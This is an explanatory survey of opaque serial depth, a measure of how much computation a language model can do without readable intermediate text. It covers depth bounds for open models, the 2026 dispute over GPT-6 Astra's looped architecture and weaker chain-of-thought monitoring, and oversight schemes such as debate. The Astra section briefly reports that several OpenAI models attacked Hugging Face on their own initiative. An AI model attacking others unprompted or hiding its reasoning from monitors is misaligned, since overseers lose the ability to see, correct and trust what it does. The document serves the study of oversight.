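*Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) relates a transformer's depth to rounds of communication among many computers. A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds of certain parallel algorithms, and such algorithms can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. If a widely held conjecture about parallel computing is right, a transformer of moderate width needs at least on the order of log n layers to find the connected parts of every network of size n.

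Depth has a similar effect in trained models. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of various sizes on rearrangements of five objects and measured the longest sequence each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Their fitted curves put the limit at about 23 rearrangements for a model with six layers of width 512. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while using 24 layers raises it to about 310. Doubling the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers.

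### Opaque serial depth

These results compare whole families of models as inputs grow. Comparing two particular models requires a number for each. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring the longest computation a model can perform without an intermediate step that people can read.

They treat everything the model does in answering a prompt as one large circuit. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Somebody marks certain points in the circuit as readable, normally the input and output tokens and the chain of thought. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from other readable points. Then

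opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(f_u),

where Depth(f) is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f and whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Without the limit on size, a giant lookup table would make every function shallow.

Using circuits avoids disputes over what counts as a layer, but finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound from the circuit the model already uses. Their algorithm starts at each readable point and traces every path backwards until it reaches another readable point. It adds up the depth of the operations along each path and keeps the largest total. Adding n numbers counts as ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

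Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This takes 2 steps.
- The second hidden layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies ReLU, which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four products, which takes 3 steps.

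The total is 9 steps. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, each of the two sums would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would be 25. Making the layers 256 times as wide adds only 16 steps.

The same method gives the following bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where T is the number of tokens:

| Model | Formula | Depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
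| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 steps.

Changing the architecture can have a much larger effect. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors and C the number of reasoning steps.

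| Architecture | Longest path that nobody can read | Bound on its depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | Once through the layers | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | Through the layers and along the whole text | O((L + T) log D) |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought, which feeds its last vector back into the first layer instead of picking a token | Through all the layers at every reasoning step | O(L·C·(log T + log D)) |
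| Any model with opaque memory that lasts between queries | Through every earlier query that contributed to the memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion, which revises many tokens together | Through one revision, if the text after each revision counts as readable | Depth of one pass |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates these bounds in seconds, rather than the hours it can take by hand. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it omits some ways of making the circuit shallower. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks in each layer. The program gave this model a depth bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably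 shallower than ordinary models.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the mixture processed 512 tokens and Gemma 3 12B processed 131,072. Cutting Gemma's text to 512 tokens would remove only 128 steps by the formula in the table, so length probably explains little of the difference. The number of layers may explain more, since the mixture had 28 and Gemma has 48.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) later used the same program and reported the opposite order, with a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model in the Gemma 4 family with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. The mixture-of-experts code sorts tokens by expert and then restores their order. This saves time without changing the model's output, but the program counts the sorting as depth. An automatically calculated bound can therefore partly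 reflect how programmers wrote the code.

### A definition in which constants mean something

Like other asymptotic limits, "polynomial size" doesn't rule out any particular circuit for a single model. For a model with a billion parameters, 10¹⁸ gates and 10⁹⁰ gates both count as polynomial, since they are the second and tenth powers of a billion.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace this limit with a fixed cap of 10²⁶ gates. The researchers, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, think this is about a million times what current leading models need.

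They also fix the precision of the gates, so that each gate can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers and output one 32-bit number. Without a fixed precision, someone could reduce the depth by packing more numbers into each gate. Gemma 3 works with 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and the first round of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. A sum of 1,152 terms then takes 10 rounds instead of 11.

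These gates can also do several operations at once, such as multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU. Under the new definition, Sheffield and colleagues obtain a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, down from 4,490. The model is the same, so a reported depth means little unless the developer also states the definition and how hard they searched for a shallow circuit. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that developers of secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

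For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 (2¹²) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Its depth is about

60 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 82 = 4,920.

The model's opaque serial depth stays at 4,920 even if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, because each token is readable. If it instead takes 10,000 latent steps by feeding its last vector back into the first layer, the depth is 10,000 × 4,920, or about 49 million. Both cases use the same number of passes through the layers, so a comparison of total work might not show the difference. Doubling the width adds only 240 to the original 4,920, and doubling the context adds 60.

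Looping falls between these cases. Running all 60 layers twice for each token gives a depth of about 9,840, and running them k times multiplies the original depth by k. In a proposed variant, different loops share stored vectors, so information can return to an earlier stage of the computation without passing through a word. The depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. "Looped transformer" can therefore describe a modest change or a very large one. This distinction became important in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

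Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a depth above 17,000 among those that write out a chain of thought. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. They calculate that depth will grow by about 22% a year if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep splitting it the same way between larger models and more data. At that rate, running every layer twice increases depth as much as about three and a half years of growth would, and 10,000 latent steps increase it as much as about 46 years would.

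Measuring depth in 32-bit gates also makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, look much deeper than similar models. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that rescales a small table of numbers, and each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But each run takes only 16 numbers from earlier layers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't contribute much to reasoning. Leaving these runs out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because other long paths remain.

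Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. Gates that handled 256-bit numbers could perform each of these procedures in one step, but the definition would then need other changes to stop a single gate from containing learned parts of the model.

They consider Kimi-K3, another unusually deep open model, a more genuine concern. It carries a hidden state from token to token, but a circuit could compute the same result with much less depth than one step per token. The measure uses the depth of this shallower circuit, even if the deployed model runs token by token.

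### One model, two depths

The measured serial depth can depend far more on which points count as readable than on the choice of gates. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times. After each revision, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the tokens to which it assigns high probability there. People can read the tokens directly, but reading the vectors takes further work.

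Engels and colleagues calculated the model's depth under both assumptions. If the vectors are unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 revisions and has a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the path covers one revision and has a depth of 23,571, which is 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the higher figure to about a third.

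To find out which assumption is better, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors. They kept only the tokens the model gave a probability of at least 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall.

Engels and colleagues then examined the tokens that remained in answers to 800 user prompts. Even after the first revision, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a token within ten positions in the final text. Most of the information passed between revisions therefore seems to be guesses about the final text. The other tokens might carry something else, and they say their argument "is not airtight".

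Sheffield and colleagues would use the higher figure. They count a point as readable only if the model first learned what to produce there by training on human material such as text, code or images. The point no longer counts if developers later add new kinds of output, make the model treat its tokens as another kind of data, or train it by sending corrections backwards through those tokens. DiffusionGemma's vectors don't meet these conditions. Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often interpret the vectors, but expect this to become harder as models grow.

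Their rule lets a developer calculate a model's depth before training it. But it doesn't account for how ordinary further training changes the text. If a model's chain of thought gradually became gibberish, the tokens would still count as readable and the model's calculated depth wouldn't change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. This test would detect such a change, but it requires a trained model.

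Someone can also read each intermediate state without understanding how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number series similar to the Fibonacci sequence, but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it. The calculation needed the 3, but the answer doesn't include it, so only someone who had kept the earlier revisions could see it.

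DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of how much a model's written reasoning and answers reveal about what influenced them. The responses in these tests ran over many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. The results therefore provide less evidence about reasoning within a single block.

### What a depth figure leaves out

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden serial computation an architecture allows, though a trained model may use only a small part of it. A developer can also train a model to do in a single forward pass several steps that it used to write out in its chain of thought. The visible text then gets shorter, but the depth stays the same because the layers already had room for those steps. Depth would be a poor guide to that change, but a test of what the model can solve without writing anything might detect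 it.

Low depth also gives little assurance about harmful acts that need little reasoning. An AI system with permission to delete a company's records, for example, may need only one short command to do so. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks involve extended planning, but they leave open whether the worst harms require it.

The measure also doesn't count how much computation happens in parallel. Suppose 100 models exchange unreadable vectors for an hour, while another model of the same kind passes such vectors only to itself for an hour. The longest path could be equally long in both cases, although the group performs 100 times as much unread computation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the largest amount of computation done by any set of models that communicate without readable text.

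## The 2026 dispute over the depth of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AI researchers argued publicly about how much reasoning OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could do without writing anything down. Most of what they knew about its architecture came from one news report and one sentence by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anyone can calculate the opaque serial depth of an open model, but outsiders depend on what the developer tells them when the model is closed.

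### The report and the reply

On the evening of 1 September, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. Reece (2026) noted the report the next day in *Astra*. According to the passages quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the technique improved the model's performance but meant that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem for Astra itself. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable, as *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out.

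Many safety researchers were alarmed. Investigators had used chains of thought to work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He was most concerned that OpenAI would later increase the hidden reasoning until the model hardly needed words.

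Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had said the report was very bad if true. After the reply, he called the increase in depth minor and said this was great news.

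Looping adds computation before each token, but a looped model can still write a chain of thought, explains Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures. Some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding of this point. Kahn describes looped models as if their only readable output were the final answer.

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Confirmed by Pachocki |
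| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | Confirmed in OpenAI's system card |
| It uses recurrent depth to a limited extent | Reported by The Information |
| It makes three or four passes per token | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* |
| It shares stored state between passes | A possibility that outsiders raised |

The status of the third claim is slightly unclear. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which implies that Astra loops to some extent. But Pachocki's statement doesn't mention looping. Raschka regards looping as highly likely but unconfirmed, and points out that a factor of two could also mean that Astra has twice as many ordinary layers.

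### What a factor of two shows

"Within a factor of two" means between half and twice GPT-4's depth. Since the statement applies to all of OpenAI's current leading models, it would be true even if GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth. Astra would then be four times as deep as Sol.

A doubling of depth since GPT-4 would be roughly in line with ordinary growth. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth of conventional models would double in about three and a half years, the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Astra's. But they found that the depth of open models had grown slowly in recent years, so a doubling could still make Astra much deeper than comparable models.

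Nobody outside OpenAI can turn the ratio into a number of steps, because GPT-4's depth isn't public. In a September version of the work by Sheffield and colleagues, Redwood Research writes that it would be surprising if any secret model with a written chain of thought were more than twice as deep as the deepest open ones. The ratio also depends on what Pachocki counted. For DiffusionGemma, changing which points count as readable changed the depth by a factor of about 26.

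### Looped layers and ordinary layers

If depth is what makes reasoning hard to monitor, it shouldn't matter whether the depth comes from loops or extra layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Both have the same depth under the formula from Sheffield and colleagues. The essay speculates that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute.

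The two models require different resources to build. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does about as much computation per token as a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22. In experiments that Raschka describes, looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics without adding parameters, but barely changed how much information a model could memorise.

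The essay therefore concludes that there is no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of the same maximum depth. The "maximum depth" condition matters because an ordinary model's depth is fixed once its developers have trained it, and making it deeper raises the cost of the whole training run. Developers of a looped model can do most of the training with a few passes, then try running it with more.

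### Turning up the loop count

Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with a depth "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether that would make it more capable. He also asked whether the architecture would make it natural to increase depth greatly in a later model.

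Suppose Astra runs all its layers four times per token, making it twice as deep as GPT-4. Running the same layers 64 times, with no change to the weights, would make it 32 times as deep as GPT-4. Each token would take about 16 times as much computation as with four passes, so OpenAI would have a reason to do this only if the extra passes helped enough to justify the added computation.

The evidence from research models is mixed. Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, in 2025. It was trained with a randomly varying number of passes and could run with up to 64. According to Raschka, its score on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight passes, while its mathematics and programming kept improving. Nanbeige's developers chose two passes because a third brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

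A literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that loop counts have fallen as models have grown. The largest looped model in the summary, with 20 billion parameters, uses two passes. In another study, ordinary looped models got worse between three and six passes and failed at nine, and performance became unpredictable above the number of passes used in training. The AI model Claude Fable wrote this summary, so its details need checking before anyone relies on them. None of these models is close to Astra's size.

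Even a few passes can save enough money for the technique to spread. Raschka describes a comparison of looped and conventional models that used similar amounts of computation per token and had similar parameter counts and storage needs. The looped models needed about 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to work towards an industry standard.

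### State shared between tokens

A low loop count limits hidden depth only if the first pass on each new token cannot use results from later passes on earlier tokens. As a transformer processes a token, it stores vectors that it can use when processing later tokens. In a standard looped model, each pass has its own storage, so the first pass on a new token can use only what was stored during the first pass on earlier tokens.

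Geiping and colleagues also describe saving memory by reusing storage. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has only five storage slots. Its sixth pass overwrites what its first pass stored. The first pass on the next token therefore reads what the sixth pass on the previous token stored, and the longest chain of computation continues from there. Each token adds about five passes to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens it has about 5,000 passes instead of ten. The model still has to write tokens, but the chain doesn't have to go through them.

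If ten passes made this model twice as deep as GPT-4, 5,000 passes would make it about 1,000 times as deep. Pachocki's statement rules out such a design if he meant the longest path through a whole answer that avoids readable tokens, but not if he meant the depth of the computation for one token, and he didn't specify which.

There is no public evidence that Astra shares state in this way. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored vectors between passes, which halved the storage but made the model perform worse, so they released the version with separate storage.

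### How low a depth limit has to be

Even a firm limit on depth may not restrict a model much. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who had been asking experts on circuit complexity about such arguments, reported their shared view that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* assumes that he meant hundreds of layers.

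The theory of looped transformers shows why experts might think so. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding paths through a network, adding two layers doubles the size of the network the model can handle, so 100 layers are enough for about 2.2 trillion points. Memory would run out long before a network reached that size, and trained models may not learn such efficient methods, but a limit of 100 layers doesn't make the problem impossible.

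Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had proposed a much looser limit. By his definition, a model relies mainly on text if every chain of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through human-readable words. He counted about 400 serial operations in one pass through GPT-3, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times before it reached the limit. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives it a depth of about 8,100. By that count, it would exceed 100,000 on the thirteenth loop, so a numerical limit on depth has to specify how to count it.

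One estimate of what extra depth achieves in practice comes from *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper by Gould and colleagues. They measured time horizons without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In their experiments with open models, multiplying the number of layers by about 1.3 doubled the time horizon, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

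If that relationship held for Astra, doubling the depth would multiply the time horizon by

2^(log 2 / log 1.3) = 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2.

If a model could do three-minute tasks without writing anything, doubling its depth would let it do 19-minute ones, so the tasks it could do unseen would be roughly six times as long.

This calculation is only suggestive. According to the essay, the experiments had several confounding factors and the figure of 1.3 is uncertain. The result is also sensitive to that figure. If doubling the time horizon took 1.2 times as many layers, twice the depth would give a 14-fold gain, but at 1.5 times as many, the gain would be about 3.3-fold. The experiments also compared models with different numbers of layers, each with its own weights, and the essay predicts that extra loops would help less.

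### What Astra can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics problems and estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results along with the institute's warnings that it had limited time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would have inflated its score.

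*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a broader test with 37 sets of tasks from *Think Fast*. It concludes that Astra's time horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. GPT-5.5's was three minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

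The tasks were too easy to give a precise figure. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and a curve fitted to the 31 sets of short-answer tasks gave a time horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary tasks, the estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

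A reader objected that the researchers had assumed much of the answer. The researchers replied that Astra already failed at some short tasks, such as most of the sudoku puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do day-long tasks without writing. The raw scores don't depend on the assumption. Astra solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% of the abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5.

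The sixfold calculation gives about 19 minutes for a model that starts at three. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, and these scores also depend on training and on how many tokens the model processes before it answers. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, although the numbers contained no information about the problems.

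Another test, LatentMathBench, is meant to isolate serial calculation. A model is given a long list of randomly generated instructions, such as "b = b − d", and must immediately give the final value of one variable. The test confirms that the model used no reasoning tokens. The model's score is the number of instructions at which it is right half the time. Astra scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as high as GPT-4.

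Some of that lead came from shortcuts. On some long but simple lists, Astra could predict the result statistically without carrying out every step. Division makes this easier, because dividing a small number by a larger one and rounding down gives 0 whatever the small number was. Two later versions of the test remove these shortcuts, one by using only swaps and the other by using only addition, subtraction and an operation on binary digits. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still completed about three times as many steps as the others.

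Astra's sevenfold lead over GPT-4 with at most twice the depth shows that depth alone is a poor guide to what a model can do unaided, but it isn't good evidence of secret recurrence. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small models to follow rearrangements, and the trend in their results suggests that tripling the length of the sequence would take only about eight more layers. Unlike Astra, those models were trained on a single task, but they show that a modest increase in depth can produce a large increase in the number of steps a model can follow.

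### Why the written reasoning became less informative

On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's main tests, a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but in two of the tests it remained even for long chains of thought.

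OpenAI also tested Astra without written reasoning and found that it could do many more tasks this way than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

Raschka thinks shorter reasoning is mostly what one should expect from a stronger model, because it makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, needs about 80% more tokens to do as well as Sol, yet few people worry that Sol is much harder to interpret than Luna. On this view, the system card doesn't show that looping caused the decline.

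This is a reasonable explanation of the shorter text, but it doesn't make the text more informative. If Astra solves a problem in its layers that Sol would have solved in its chain of thought, a reader sees less of the solution, whether the cause is looping or better training. Raschka also accepts that capable models may do more computation internally instead of writing it out.

OpenAI's staff rejected architecture as the cause. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gave several reasons, including that better initial training had made models much smarter without written reasoning. The statement in the system card is narrower. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture didn't explain why Astra had become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, but was still investigating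 the causes.

*astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater ability alone to explain. It estimates that Astra's general abilities would predict a time horizon of five to nine minutes in the UK institute's test, where the measured figure was 30.9 minutes. Recurrent depth is its suspected cause, but it also considers other changes in training, including accidental pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood Research also considers the cause unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

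OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop, then comparing what each can do without writing out its reasoning. If Astra's loop count is adjustable, OpenAI could also measure how the model's time horizon changes with each additional loop.

### Disclosures since September

According to Kahn, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture later. The company updated the system card several times up to 29 September, but the listed changes include no such details. In November, Sheffield and colleagues were still citing his original sentence for Astra's depth.

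OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show its models are aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit in the system card. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers would send such a report to the EU's AI Office.

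## Oversight schemes compared by complexity class

People can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought only if they can follow the reasoning and have time to read it. Researchers have therefore proposed schemes for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people couldn't check unaided. To compare the schemes, some researchers replace the human supervisor with a polynomial-time program and ask which problems it could settle with the scheme's help. Those problems form a complexity class, a set of problems that computers can solve within some limit on resources. A larger class suggests that people could supervise much stronger systems, but it doesn't show how long those systems would have to compute or how many hours people would have to spend judging.

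### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the comparison of oversight schemes by complexity class, along with a scheme of its own. Two AI agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins. In one example, the agents are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare beaches or temperatures unless an agent thinks it can win on that point.

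The scheme depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate saves the judge work by following a single path through a tree of claims. Suppose a question splits into ten sub-questions, each splits into ten more, and so on for eight levels, ending in 10⁸ small questions. At a minute each, one person would need about 190 years without a break to answer them all. In a debate, Alice answers the ten sub-questions, Bob picks the answer he thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that sub-question until they reach a small question. The judge inspects eight steps, which takes eight minutes at the same rate.

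Counting primes shows how this works when the answer is exact. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she says 97 below 512 and 76 above, Bob points to the upper half, which contains only 75. After ten halvings, only one number is left, such as 1,003, and Alice has to claim it is prime. The judge checks that her counts add up at each step, and then that 1,003 is 17 × 59.

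In a debate between optimal debaters, a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes below 2ⁿ is one example, because a program can test the numbers one by one and needs to store only the current number and the count. Without debate, a judge who checks a single proposed solution can settle only problems in NP.

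EXP contains the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE, because a program with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible memory states, so it must stop or start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that classified images of handwritten digits from only six pixels each. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

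### Hubinger's ranking

In 2020, Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extended the comparison to several other schemes:

- Amplification trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, puts those to the model and combines the answers. In a variant, the person rates the model's answers instead of writing better ones.
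- Recursive reward modelling trains one model to predict how a person with AI assistance would rate a result, and another to earn high ratings.
- Market making trains one model to predict what a person will conclude, and another to find arguments that change the prediction.

Some versions let people and models use pointers, which are short references to texts of any length. A person can then work with a text too long to read by looking at small parts of it.

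| Scheme | Original ranking | Revised ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of each debater | NEXP (problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time) | NEXP |
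| Amplification or market making with pointers | R (every problem that some program can solve eventually) | R |

Hubinger revised the first proof for amplification within weeks. The original simulates a computer by putting the entire contents of its memory into each question, so the memory has to be small enough for a person to read. A commenter sketched a better strategy, and Hubinger was already preparing a similar proof. In the revised proof, each question asks about one memory cell at one step, such as what cell 5 contains at step 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Writing that step number takes only about 1,000 binary digits, and the person can work out the answer from a few answers about the previous step.

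Amplification thus moved above debate, although nobody had changed how it trains a model. Every entry in the ranking is a lower bound, so a scheme's position partly reflects how hard people have looked for proofs about it. The new strategy is impossible to carry out in full, since tracing the answers back to the start would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The proof assumes that an optimal model already gives the right answer at every step.

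The discussion under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* focused mainly on this assumption. One commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models in these proofs. If the arguments for a scheme's safety cover only optimal models, they don't show that the models people actually train are safe.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, agreed that real models won't be optimal but still found the proofs useful. He also said he trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy under ideal conditions. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models may not carry over to real ones, and suggested reading the proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful the schemes are in theory. On this view, developers would still need separate guarantees for models that aren't optimal.

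Shah also objected to treating people as polynomial-time programs. He said he could solve a small instance of an NP-hard logic puzzle but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P.

### What the honest debater has to compute

The prime-counting debate is easy for the judge but may be impossible for an honest debater. Alice can invent false counts almost instantly, but to know which half of the range she has miscounted, Bob has to count the primes in each half. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes below 2ⁿ. For n = 200, that is about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The judge would only have to follow 200 halvings and test one number.

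Classifying a debate scheme as PSPACE reflects a limit on the judge's time but not on the honest debater's, which may be exponential. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that limit both. If solving a problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When T is one million, T log₂ T is about 20 million. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her solution, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Without a limit on the honest debater's time, an honest language model might have to search through every possible solution to win, as the 2024 version of the paper explains.

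Doubly-efficient debate protocols work only if a person could, with enough time, check the whole written argument, so they cover fewer problems than the original debate scheme. The original therefore ranks higher by complexity class, even though it may require an honest debater to do an impossible amount of work.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large if people disagree. In one example from the paper, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call one study clearly flawed. If the opposing model objects, the judge asks many people and compares the result with the estimate. The number of people needed grows as K², where K measures how much the final answer depends on individual judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most p, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most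 Kp.

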